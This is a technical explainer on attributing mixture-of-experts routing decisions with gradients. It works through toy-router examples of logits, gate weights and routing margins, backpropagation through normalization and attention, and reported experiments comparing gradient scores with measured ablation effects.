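# Explaining mixture-of-experts routing with gradients, and what remains possible when a model is frozen, non-differentiable or closed

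## What does a router decide, and what would count as explaining its choice?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which run on any one piece of input. This design lets developers add parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, without a matching rise in computation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the open model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them on each token (a word or a fragment of one). A small component called the router picks which experts run, separately for each token in each mixture-of-experts layer. Developers usually train the router and the experts together without assigning subjects to the experts, so researchers have to work out afterwards why the router chose particular experts for a given token.

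### One token's path through the layer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each hidden state separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single network with a set of experts, which are usually feed-forward networks themselves. In gpt-oss-120b, the hidden state has 2,880 numbers, and each of the 36 layers has 128 experts.

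Call the hidden state that reaches the layer x. The router multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for each expert:

ℓ = Wx

Each entry of ℓ is a router logit, the raw score of one expert for this token. Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest logits, and the others do not run at all. In the gpt-oss models k is 4. The surviving logits then go through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

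gᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), where j runs over the selected experts only

These are the gate weights. The layer multiplies the output of each selected expert, Eᵢ(x), by its gate weight and adds up the results:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), again over the selected experts

The model adds y to the token's hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. Expert 7 in one layer and expert 7 in the next are unrelated despite sharing a number. A token in gpt-oss-120b therefore passes through 36 routers and 144 experts. Each router after the first receives a hidden state that earlier experts have changed. Attention also mixes in information from the preceding text, so a word many sentences back can affect which experts process the current token.

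Suppose a toy layer has four experts, k = 2, and router logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0. The layer runs experts 1 and 2, and a softmax over their two logits gives gate weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. Some models instead apply the softmax to all the experts and then select the top two, which *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives as the standard formula. This selects the same two experts, because a softmax preserves the order of the scores, but their weights are now about 0.45 and 0.28 and no longer sum to one.

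Suppose a small change in the text raises expert 3's logit from 1.4 to 1.45 and leaves the other logits unchanged. Under the gpt-oss rule, the same experts run with the same weights. If the logit rises to 1.6 instead, expert 3 replaces expert 2, whose weight falls from 0.38 to zero, and expert 3 gets a weight of 0.40. The router's output thus has a discrete part, the set of experts that run, and a continuous part, their weights. The weights vary smoothly with the logits until two logits cross and the set changes.

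### What a gradient measures here

The gradient of a number that a model computes is a list of how fast that number would rise or fall if each input value changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. Software gets the whole list from one forward run, which stores the intermediate values, and one backward run, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the end of the computation to the start. These rates are exact only for vanishingly small changes. For a linear router, the gradient of logit ℓᵢ with respect to x is row i of W, so it needs no backward run. Tracing the gradient back to the words of a prompt requires a backward run through every earlier layer.

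*Router Drift Control* (2026), a paper on training these models by reinforcement learning, works out what the slopes look like inside the layer when the selected set stays fixed. For a selected expert j, the derivative of the layer's output with respect to its logit is

∂y/∂ℓⱼ = gⱼ (Eⱼ(x) − y)

Raising the logit moves the layer's output towards what expert j computed, and the effect is larger if that expert already has a large weight or its output is far from the blend. For an expert outside the set, the derivative is zero. (If the softmax runs over all experts, a losing logit is still in the denominator, so raising it shrinks the output slightly, but this effect doesn't depend on what the losing expert would have computed.) In the toy layer, then, the slope of the output with respect to expert 3's logit doesn't show that expert 3 is a tenth of a point from being selected. The logit itself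 still has a usable slope with respect to x. The right quantity to differentiate therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Explaining why a router selected an expert requires comparing that expert's logit with the others, because a logit of 1.4 is too low for selection in the toy layer but would easily be high enough in a layer where the other scores were lower. The natural quantity to explain is the routing margin, an expert's logit minus the score it must exceed to be selected.

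A label such as "the medical expert" will rarely explain why an expert ran on a particular token, because experts seem to be only loosely specialized. Lasy and colleagues tested for specialization in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, which has 32 experts per layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a handful of active features, most of them readable as concepts. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and clustered them by meaning. If an expert had a single specialty, all 20 would fall in one cluster. At layer 20, they fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with roughly 16.6 for features assigned at random. Explaining why an expert ran on a particular token therefore requires knowing which of its many triggers was present.

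A separate question is how much the expert contributed once it ran. The gate weight alone does not measure this, because it multiplies a vector, and a large weight on a short vector, or on one that later layers ignore, may change very little. The router's scores were also a poor guide to usefulness in an experiment reported in *Beyond Routing* (2026), on a model that selects eight experts per token. The experiment compared the router's ranking of those eight with the improvement in the model's later predictions when each expert in turn got all the weight. The top-scored expert was the best choice in 17.2% of samples, compared with 12.5% for a random pick, and the average rank correlation between score and usefulness was close to zero, at 0.030. A gradient of the later prediction loss ranked the same experts much better, with a correlation of 0.595. So the router may well choose a useful set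 of experts, even though its scores within that set carry almost no information about which ones are most useful.

Finally, one can ask which parts of the input affected the model's final output. Routing is only part of the explanation, because a word may change the answer through attention while every token keeps the same experts. A word may also switch a token to another expert that computes nearly the same thing, leaving the answer unchanged.

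Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores, which measure how much each part of an input explains an output, have no fixed meaning until the analyst states five things: the score being explained, what stays fixed, the target output, the process that generates it, and which features may receive credit. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", the model's own preceding words, but if only the prompt can, the credit goes to "black". Both attributions are correct answers to different questions. On OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, with 120 questions from a public dataset, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit and the question received 25% when every earlier token was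 eligible. For a mixture-of-experts model, the analyst must also state whether the original routing stays fixed or the routers choose again as the input changes.

### The claim about frozen models

In *RPATH*, Abraha and Lucet (2026) present a method for explaining routing in models that forecast time series such as electricity use. They write that gradient approaches "require differentiable routing and fail for frozen deployed models". They define "post-hoc" methods as those that work on frozen models without retraining, and in a table comparing methods they mark gradient methods as not post-hoc. Their related-work section makes a milder claim, that gradient analysis needs differentiable mechanisms and access to internals that deployed systems may not provide.

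"Frozen", "non-differentiable" and "closed" describe three separate conditions. A model is frozen when nobody updates its weights any more. A selection step is non-differentiable when its output changes in jumps, as in top-k selection, where the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at a tie. A model is closed to an analyst who cannot read its weights, activations (the intermediate values it computes) or routing.

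A model can be frozen, non-differentiable or closed without being the other two. A copy of gpt-oss-20b on a university server is frozen and has a top-k step, but the people running it can read every number in it. A model halfway through training can have the same top-k step while its weights are still changing. A conventional model without experts, sold through a web interface, is frozen and closed but has no selection step. Abraha and Lucet worked on Time-MoE-50M, a public model with 12 layers of eight experts and k = 2. They kept its weights fixed and attached hooks to its routers, pieces of code that copy out the logits during a forward pass. Their method doesn't use gradients, but it requires access to the model's internals.

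For an analyst, the practical question is usually how much access they have to the model. The table lists four levels. With "hosted access", someone else keeps the weights and runs the model, but the analyst can read, and perhaps edit, internal values remotely.

| Access level | What the analyst can read | Gradients | What the analyst can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Weights, activations, all router logits | Yes, with enough memory for a backward run | Inputs, activations, weights and the routing itself |
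| Hosted access to internals | The internal values the host exposes | Only if the host supports backward runs | Inputs, plus whatever internal edits the host permits |
| Routing traces only | Which experts ran for each token and layer, sometimes with scores | No | Inputs, if the analyst can submit new ones; otherwise nothing |
| Black-box access | Outputs, sometimes with token probabilities | No | Inputs |

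Freezing does not appear as a row, since a frozen model can sit at any of the four levels.

### Which models have routers

The mixture-of-experts architecture is common and well documented among models with open weights. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, describes top-k selection for each token among many small experts as the most common recipe for large mixture-of-experts language models, with DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 as examples. Kimi K2 selects 8 of 384 experts and uses 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters per token. The model card for its successor, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and a router in 92 of its 93 layers. Some designs vary the amount of computation. The survey lists LongCat-2.0 as dynamic, with between 33 and 56 billion active parameters.

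Google has confirmed that some of its closed models use a mixture of experts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer that learns to route each token to a subset of its parameters, but doesn't give the number of experts or the value of k. Gemini 3 Flash builds on Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash, and 3.6 Flash on 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). Outside users reach Gemini 3 Pro through Google's apps and an API (a web interface for programs), so they belong in the bottom row of the table even though they know the model has a router.

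OpenAI published the full layer design of its gpt-oss models but not of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not the architecture, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model has experts.

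## How does a gradient explain a routing decision?

Suppose a router has three experts, selects two of them for each token, and reads a hidden state of only two numbers. Its weight vectors, the rows of W, are

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (0.5, 0.4)

and the hidden state is x = (1, 0.8). Each logit is the dot product of a weight vector with x, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The logits are 1.0 for expert 1, 0.8 for expert 2 and 0.82 for expert 3, so experts 1 and 3 run, and expert 2 misses selection by 0.02. A real router uses the same algebra with thousands of entries.

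To explain why expert 3 ran, an analyst can differentiate its logit, its gate weight or its margin over expert 2. The three gradients differ, and in this example the gradients of the gate weight and the margin have opposite signs in both entries.

### The logit and the gate weight

The logit is the simplest case because its gradient is the expert's weight vector, which for expert 3 is (0.5, 0.4). Both entries are positive, so increasing either number raises expert 3's logit. However, each unit added to the second number raises expert 2's logit by 1 and expert 3's by only 0.4, which favors expert 2.

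The gate weight is a ratio of exponentials, and the quotient rule gives its derivatives. For two different selected experts i and j,

∂gᵢ/∂ℓᵢ = gᵢ(1 − gᵢ)

∂gᵢ/∂ℓⱼ = −gᵢgⱼ

When the softmax is applied only to the selected experts, 1 and 3, their gates are about 0.545 and 0.455. A small increase in either expert's logit raises that expert's gate by 0.248 times the increase and lowers the other gate by the same amount. Both gates have zero slope with respect to expert 2's logit.

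The slope gᵢ(1 − gᵢ) is largest, at 0.25, when gᵢ is 0.5, and shrinks as gᵢ approaches 0 or 1. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) reports that in one language model with two experts per token and normalized weights, the larger weight averaged about 0.71. The slope at that weight is 0.21, and at a weight of 0.99 it would be 0.01. A small gate gradient can therefore occur because the input leads the router to give one expert nearly all the weight, so it doesn't show that the input hardly matters.

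The gradient for expert 2 is zero because training software treats top-k selection as a mask of ones and zeros and holds that mask constant in the backward pass. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) does the same when it applies top-k to neurons inside a network. *Explicit Sparse Transformer* (2019) used the same rule for attention scores, with a derivative of one for entries above the cutoff and zero for those below. Away from a tie, passing gradients only through the selected experts gives the exact slope of the function the model computes, although *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) calls it an approximation. The gradient leaves out the jump at the tie.

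Applying the chain rule once more gives the gate's gradient with respect to the hidden state:

∇gᵢ = gᵢ(wᵢ − w̄), where w̄ = Σⱼ gⱼwⱼ over the selected experts

This compares expert i's weight vector with the average weight vector of the experts that are running. For expert 3 it comes to (−0.124, 0.099), so raising the second entry of x should increase expert 3's share. As that entry rises from 0.8 to 0.833, expert 3's gate rises from 0.455 to 0.458. Above 0.833, expert 2's logit exceeds expert 3's, and expert 3's gate is zero.

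### The routing margin

The routing margin puts the missing competitor back. Lasy and colleagues define it for expert e as

mₑ = ℓₑ − τₑ

where τₑ is the k-th highest logit among all the other experts. For a selected expert, that threshold is the best logit outside the selected set. For an excluded expert, it is the weakest logit inside. The toy margins are 0.2 for expert 1, 0.02 for expert 3 and −0.02 for expert 2, and the positive ones belong to the experts that run. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, use a single margin for the whole decision in models that select two experts: the second-highest logit minus the third-highest. In the toy router this is again expert 3's lead of 0.02 over expert 2.

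Call the expert that sets the threshold the rival, r. As long as the same expert remains the rival, the margin is a difference of two linear functions, and its gradient with respect to x is a difference of two weight vectors:

∇mₑ = wₑ − wᵣ

For expert 3 against expert 2, this is (0.5, −0.6). The first entry of x supports expert 3's selection, and the second works against it. The gate gradient had the opposite signs because it compared expert 3 with expert 1, which was already safely selected and so would not replace another expert.

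The margin also gives the distance to a swap. Adding a small vector δ to x changes the margin by δ · ∇m, and the shortest δ that brings the margin to zero points directly against the gradient. Its length is

|m| / ‖∇m‖ = 0.02 / 0.781 ≈ 0.026

The step is about (−0.016, +0.020), or 2% of the length of x. It takes x to (0.984, 0.820), where experts 2 and 3 tie at 0.820. If x moves any further in the same direction, expert 2 replaces expert 3. This distance is in the space of hidden states, though, and there may be no rewording of the prompt that moves the hidden state in exactly that direction.

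The size of the lead in trained models varies with depth, judging by a vision model in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021). Its router added random noise to the logits, with a standard deviation of one divided by the number of experts. The noise typically changed the selection about 15% of the time in earlier layers and 2–3% in deeper ones.

### Why the difference of two vectors matters

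Anything that raises all the logits equally cancels out of the margin, and the weight vectors in a trained router can share a large component that does this. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) compares two models of about a billion parameters that differed only in how they kept the experts evenly used. One was trained with an auxiliary balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use, and the other adjusted a bias on each expert's score. In three layers, the average cosine similarity between the router's weight vectors (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the penalty, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the biases.

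If two experts' weight vectors have equal length and cosine similarity c, the gradient of one expert's logit has cosine similarity √((1 − c)/2) with the gradient of its margin over the other. This similarity is 0.43 at c = 0.63 and 0.66 at c = 0.13. So in the model trained with the penalty, explaining a single logit would mostly identify directions that also raise the rival's logit.

A direction can align almost perfectly with an expert's weight vector and still reduce that expert's margin over a competitor. In the toy router, the direction (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with w₃. Moving x one unit along it raises expert 3's logit by 0.64 but expert 2's by 0.71, so expert 3's margin falls. This matters for a shortcut that Lasy and colleagues tried, which ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction aligned with an expert's weight vector. When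 they kept few features per expert, the shortcut predicted selection less well than the margin's gradient did.

### How the gating formula changes the gradient

Models turn logits into gate weights in several ways. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes four combinations, using softmax or sigmoid scores, each with or without renormalization (dividing the selected scores by their sum). A sigmoid maps each logit to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The table applies these rules to the toy router and gives the slope of expert 3's gate with respect to each logit. Softmax over all the experts followed by renormalization gives the same weights as softmax over only the selected experts, because the shared denominator cancels, so both appear in the first row.

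| Gate rule | Gates of experts 1 and 3 | Slope for expert 3's logit | Slope for expert 1's logit | Slope for expert 2's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the selected experts | 0.545 and 0.455 | 0.248 | −0.248 | 0 |
| Softmax over all experts | 0.377 and 0.315 | 0.216 | −0.119 | −0.097 |
| Sigmoid | 0.731 and 0.694 | 0.212 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, renormalized | 0.513 and 0.487 | 0.076 | −0.067 | 0 |

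Only the softmax over all experts gives expert 2 a non-zero entry. *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that, during training, unselected scores may receive gradients through the model where the normalization permits it. But the −0.097 indicates very little about how close expert 2 is to selection, because the slope does not change sharply as its logit approaches a tie with a selected expert's. If its logit were 0.5 instead of 0.8, so that it trailed by 0.32 rather than 0.02, the slope would still be −0.085.

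With plain sigmoid gates, even the selected experts' scores don't affect one another's weights. *Conditional Adapters* (2023), which uses top-k to choose tokens rather than experts, notes that a sigmoid normalizes each score independently, while under a softmax an update that raises one score lowers the others. A sigmoid also flattens out, and its slope is only 0.007 at a logit of 5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the sigmoid of DeepSeek-V3 with the square root of a softplus, ln(1 + eˡ) for a logit l, whose slope at the same point is 0.22. Comparing gate gradients across the two models would therefore show large differences that come from the formula alone.

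When a router selects one expert (k = 1) and applies softmax after the selection, the gate is a number divided by itself, so it always equals 1 and its gradient is zero. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* applied softmax before top-k partly because a k = 1 model would otherwise have zero routing gradients almost everywhere. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) applied softmax after top-k in every model with k above 1, because this gave a lower validation loss with many small experts, but applied it before top-k in its k = 1 model to avoid the zero gradient. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* deliberately fixes the gate at 1 because its experts are small add-ons already trained at full strength.

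The margin still has a gradient in all these cases. If the toy router selected only one expert, expert 1 would run with a constant gate of 1, but its margin over expert 3 would be 0.18, with gradient (0.5, −0.4). Abraha and Lucet's statement that gradient approaches require differentiable routing applies here to the gate weight, but not to the margin that determined which expert ran.

Some models also add a bias to each expert's score that affects only selection. In DeepSeek-V3, according to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, training lowers the bias on overloaded experts and raises it on underloaded ones. The biased scores determine which experts run, and the unbiased scores set their weights. In the toy router, a bias of 0.03 on expert 2 would raise its score to 0.83 and put it ahead of expert 3. The margin has to include these biases, or some selected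 experts will appear to have lost to experts that weren't selected. The biases don't depend on x, so if the model adds them to the logits, the gradient is still wₑ − wᵣ. If it adds them after a sigmoid, the margin is a difference of sigmoid scores, so each weight vector in the gradient is multiplied by the slope of its expert's sigmoid.

### From the router back to the words

So far x has been the vector that the router multiplies by its weights. To get from x back to the prompt, we apply the chain rule backwards through everything that produced x, starting with a normalization step. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), gpt-oss-20b applies RMSNorm to the hidden state before the router computes its 32 logits, adding a constant bias to each. RMSNorm divides a vector by ρ, the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplies each entry by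 a learned scale.

With the learned scales set to 1, a gradient v at the router's input becomes, for a hidden state x with d entries,

(1/ρ) · (v − x (x · v) / (dρ²))

The subtracted term removes the part of v that points along x. Rescaling the hidden state x leaves the normalized vector unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), so the gradient with respect to x must be perpendicular to x.

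This affects gradient times input, a common scoring method that multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the input. For the linear toy router, the products for expert 3's margin are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 and −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48, which add up to exactly the margin, 0.02. If (1, 0.8) is instead the hidden state before RMSNorm, the margin becomes 0.022 and the products become +0.539 and −0.539, which add up to zero. Their signs still show whether each entry pushes the margin up or down, but the products no longer split the margin between the entries. Holding ρ fixed at its measured value restores the sum to 0.022, but ignores that removing part of the hidden state would also change ρ.

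Before the normalization comes attention, which is how other words enter the calculation. For the current token, attention gives each position s a weight αₛ, from a softmax over match scores, and adds up the vectors vₛ that those positions supply. Call the sum a, and let v be the margin's gradient where it arrives at a. It then reaches position s by two routes. One goes through the content that s supplied and has strength αₛ. The other goes through the match score, for which the slope of the margin is

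αₛ v · (vₛ − a)

This has the same form as the slope of a layer's output with respect to a selected expert's logit, because both come from a softmax that weights a sum. The gradient through both routes shrinks as αₛ shrinks. A word that receives almost no attention therefore gets almost no credit from that attention step, even if a different word in its place would have received a lot of attention.

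The backward pass continues through the earlier layers. In each earlier mixture-of-experts layer, it goes through the experts that ran and their gate weights, with the selection of experts held fixed. So the gradient of a margin at layer 20 accounts for the next-ranked expert at layer 20, but not for any change in which experts are selected at layers 1 to 19 that the same change of wording might cause.

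The backward pass ends at the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the bottom of the model. The margin can be differentiated with respect to these vectors, but not with respect to the tokens' identities, which are discrete. Multiplying each entry of a token's embedding by the matching entry of its gradient and adding up the products gives the token a signed score. The score is a linear estimate of how much the margin would fall if the embedding became zero. No word has an embedding of zero, so to estimate the effect of a particular replacement, an analyst can instead multiply the gradient by the new embedding minus the old one and add up the products.

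Splitting the toy example's hidden state into two parts shows how to read such scores. The current token supplies (0.8, 0.2), and attention copies the remaining (0.2, 0.6) from an earlier word. The dot product with the margin gradient (0.5, −0.6) is +0.28 for the token's own part and −0.26 for the earlier word's. The earlier word nearly kept expert 3 from being selected. Without it, the logits would be 0.8, 0.2 and 0.48, and expert 3 would lead expert 2 by 0.28, which matches the score of the token's own part.

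If we instead remove the token's own part, the scores correctly predict that expert 3 will trail expert 2 by 0.26 (their logits are 0.34 and 0.6). But expert 3 still runs, because expert 1's logit has fallen to 0.2. Expert 3's rival is now expert 1 rather than expert 2, so its actual margin is +0.14. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores this possibility. Javat and Kazakov keep the same two experts when they remeasure a margin after an intervention. This makes the before and after figures comparable, but a negative figure does not always mean that the expert was dropped.

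### Credit for features and earlier layers

An analyst can also stop the backward run partway and give credit to something inside the model. Lasy and colleagues do this with sparse autoencoder features. A feature f has an activation z, which says how strongly it is present, and a direction d in the hidden state. Its contribution to expert e's margin is

c = z d · ∇mₑ

Removing the feature should lower the margin by about c. If the features describe the router's own input, c equals z d · (wₑ − wᵣ). To describe an expert from these per-token contributions, the researchers set negative contributions to zero, average the rest over tokens sent to the expert, and subtract the same average over tokens sent elsewhere. A feature that supports the expert on all tokens, whether or not they are sent to it, therefore gets a low score. The researchers assign each feature to at most one expert and keep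 the top 45 for each. A language model then reads example passages for those features and writes a description of when the expert runs.

Javat and Kazakov attribute routing decisions to earlier layers. They built models in which each router takes as input both the hidden state and a running record of 128 numbers per token, and each layer adds an update to that record. An update's direct contribution to a later margin is its dot product with the difference between the two experts' weights on the record. These contributions sum exactly to the record's share of the margin. Their gradient score instead multiplies the update by the gradient of the margin at the point where the layer made the update. This also counts indirect effects, such as when an update changes the expert weighting in the next layer and thereby the hidden state at the later router. The two scores can therefore rank the same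 updates differently, and the gradient scores came closer to the measured effects of removing updates. For models without a running record, Javat and Kazakov apply the same idea to what earlier components add to the hidden state.

The extra information takes more compute because each margin needs its own backward pass. Explaining every routing decision in a 1,000-token prompt would take 24,000 backward passes in gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers. Javat and Kazakov took 1.1 to 3.2 seconds on one GPU to extract the gradients for four decisions in models of about 1.4 billion parameters.

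### Gradients with respect to the router's weights

Gradients with respect to token embeddings show which words favoured one expert over another. Gradients with respect to activations show which internal features or earlier layers carried that influence. Both describe how a frozen model processes one text. Gradients with respect to the router's weights instead show how training would change the router, although the formulas look alike. The logit wₑ · x has gradient wₑ with respect to x and gradient x with respect to wₑ.

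Training on a token adds a multiple of its hidden state x to each selected expert's weight vector. The multiplier reflects whether more of that expert would have lowered the loss. If the gates are computed over the selected experts only, the prediction loss doesn't update the other experts' vectors. Ahrac and colleagues point out that, over many tokens, each weight vector accumulates a weighted sum of the hidden states that the router sent to its expert. To test how much of a router this accounts for, they replaced the learned weight vectors with running averages of those hidden states and sent each token to the experts with the most similar averages. Their router spread tokens across experts more evenly than the learned routers they compared it with, and the model's predictions got only modestly worse.

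That result implies that the margin gradient, wₑ − wᵣ, roughly points from the kind of token the rival handled during training towards the kind that expert e handled. The balancing penalty blurs this distinction, because for every token its gradient adds a multiple of x to every expert's weight vector, whether or not that expert was selected. According to Ahrac and colleagues, this makes the weight vectors more alike.

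The term "router sensitivity" can refer to weights rather than inputs. Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, use it for how much the length of each expert's weight vector changes during brief further training. They trained a small add-on to the router of Mixtral-8×7B, ranked the experts by this change, discarded the add-on and deleted the half that had changed least. The reduced model scored 27.54% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 16.31% after deleting experts at random and 44.83% for the full model. The ranking identifies experts that the model uses across a body of training text. It would be the same for every prompt, so it cannot explain why a particular token went to a particular expert.

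## How well do gradient explanations predict the effect of a real change?

A gradient score predicts how much removing a component will change a routing margin. If a component scores 0.3, removing it should lower the margin by about 0.3. Anyone who can edit the model's internals can check this with an intervention, by removing the component, rerunning the model and measuring the margin again. One backward pass scores every component, but each removal needs its own run, so checking all the scores takes a lot of compute.

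### Removing earlier components one at a time

Javat and Kazakov made this comparison on two families of small mixture-of-experts models, one from SmolLM2-135M and the other from Gemma-3-270M. They copied the feed-forward network in each layer of the original model into 16 experts, re-randomized part of each copy and trained the result on about 30 billion tokens. Each router selects two of the 16, and a further shared expert always runs. For each family, they trained three copies of the ordinary model from different random seeds.

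Javat and Kazakov tested 96 routing decisions per family, from 24 passages of prose, code and mathematics. They chose the decisions by a fixed rule, regardless of how close each decision was or how its test came out. For each decision, they ranked the components that earlier layers had added to the hidden state, removed them one at a time and recomputed the rest of the model each time. They measured how much each removal changed the margin between the second-ranked and third-ranked experts, in either direction.

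Besides gradient times component, the comparison included a method from *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that splits up a router's scores using only a forward pass. It used both the method's original variance score and a version adapted to the same margin. Simpler methods ranked components by vector length, by how recent their layer was, or at random.

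The table gives averages over the three seeds, with SmolLM2 first and Gemma second. Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Top-source accuracy is the share of decisions in which a method's first choice had the largest effect. Regret is the gap between that largest effect and the effect of the method's first choice, so lower is better.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation | Top-source accuracy | Regret |
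|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times component | 0.721 / 0.782 | 0.326 / 0.521 | 0.404 / 0.207 |
| Forward-only decomposition, adapted to the margin | 0.570 / 0.620 | 0.212 / 0.389 | 0.581 / 0.300 |
| Forward-only decomposition, variance score | 0.653 / 0.672 | 0.090 / 0.375 | 0.698 / 0.347 |
| Length of the component | 0.662 / 0.600 | 0.319 / 0.260 | 0.503 / 0.455 |
| Most recent layer first | 0.125 / 0.231 | 0.090 / 0.330 | 0.683 / 0.373 |
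| Random | −0.030 / −0.068 | 0.007 / 0.035 | 0.916 / 0.853 |

Gradient times component came closest to the measured order in both families, but it missed the single most influential component in about two-thirds of decisions for SmolLM2 and nearly half for Gemma. Random guessing would miss it far more often, because each decision had around 56 candidate components in SmolLM2 and 42 in Gemma, judging by the four decisions per family that Javat and Kazakov used to time the methods. An analyst can therefore use the scores to shortlist a few components, then remove those to find out which matters most.

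With only three seeds, some of these differences are uncertain. In SmolLM2, the 95% interval for the gradient's top-source accuracy (0.154 to 0.499) contains the whole interval for component length (0.240 to 0.398). In Gemma, the two intervals don't overlap. The test also ignores direction because it measures the effect as an absolute change, so a score that predicted a fall in the margin would not be penalized if the margin rose by the same amount.

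### How the forward-only decomposition works

Li and colleagues start from the fact that transformer layers add to the hidden state and never overwrite it. Just before a router reads it, the hidden state is a sum of the token's embedding, the outputs of all attention steps so far and the outputs of all earlier mixture-of-experts layers. To pass this sum through RMSNorm piece by piece, Li and colleagues divide every component by ρ, the root mean square of the full sum. Component c then adds

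sₑ(c) = wₑ · (γ ⊙ c) / ρ

to the logit of expert e, where γ is the vector of learned scales and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The sub-scores of all the components add up to the logit.

The same step also works inside each component. An attention output splits into the outputs of its attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), and each head's output splits into what it copied from each earlier token. The output of a mixture-of-experts layer splits into the weighted outputs of the experts that ran.

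Li and colleagues measure a component's influence by the variance of its sub-scores across experts, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change which experts are selected. In a router with three experts, the variance is zero for a component that adds 0.5 to every logit and 0.047 for one that adds 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. They also read a positive sub-score as promoting an expert and a negative one as inhibiting it. This can be misleading, because a component that subtracts 0.5 from every logit has only negative sub-scores but puts no expert at a disadvantage.

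The method was applied to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, using web text cut to 32 tokens per sample. Earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually influenced routing more than attention did, except in the first few layers. In OLMoE, the direct influence of the token's embedding was strong in the first two layers and then dropped quickly. So by the middle of OLMoE, the token influences the router mostly through what earlier layers have computed from it.

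A few experts influenced routing many layers later. In OLMoE, the influence of expert 9 in layer 1 (counting from 0) peaked around layer 6 and again near layer 10, while that of expert 30 in layer 2 kept growing until the last layer. To check that high variance matters for selection, Li and colleagues set the sub-scores from each expert in layer 1 to zero in turn and looked at the rankings in layers 5, 10 and 15. Zeroing expert 9's sub-scores changed the rankings of the originally selected experts by far the most. However, this check removes only the expert's direct contribution to the later logits. In a separate ablation, they found that expert 9 in layer 1 controls whether expert 14 in layer 4 is active, and that the strong influence on later layers requires both. Some of the influence that the decomposition attributes to expert 14 therefore comes from expert 9.

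Variance covers all the experts. For a single decision, Javat and Kazakov instead subtracted a component's sub-score for the third-ranked expert from its sub-score for the second. In both families, this difference had a lower rank correlation than the variance did, although one would expect it to better predict changes in the margin between those two experts. A component's length may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues prove that length limits how large the variance can be, and length alone had a similar correlation with the measured effects. Removing a long vector is likely to disturb a lot of later computation, including parts that no direct sub-score covers.

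### Exact contributions and actual effects

Javat and Kazakov ran the same kind of test on their models with a running record for the routers. They call the exact list of each update's direct contributions the ledger. In SmolLM2, the rank correlation with the effects of removing updates was 0.369 for the ledger's scores and 0.769 for the gradient times the update. In Gemma, the correlations were 0.823 and 0.890. The ledger's top-ranked update was the most influential one in 25.0% of SmolLM2 decisions and 80.2% of Gemma decisions, compared with 77.1% and 84.4% for the gradient's top-ranked update.

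The ledger leaves out indirect effects, which can outweigh the direct ones. For example, an update might add 0.10 directly to a later margin but also raise the weight of an expert in a layer in between, which lowers that margin by 0.30. The ledger lists the update as +0.10, but removing the update raises the margin by 0.20. Ranked by size, a second update that only adds 0.15 directly would be above the first in the ledger but below it in measured effect. The gradient includes both direct and indirect effects, so it gives roughly −0.20 for the first update and +0.15 for the second.

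It isn't clear why the ledger did so much worse in SmolLM2. The decisions tested there came after 18.5 updates on average, compared with 14 in Gemma, which leaves more room for indirect effects. But these rankings come from one trained copy per family, so the gap could also be specific to those copies.

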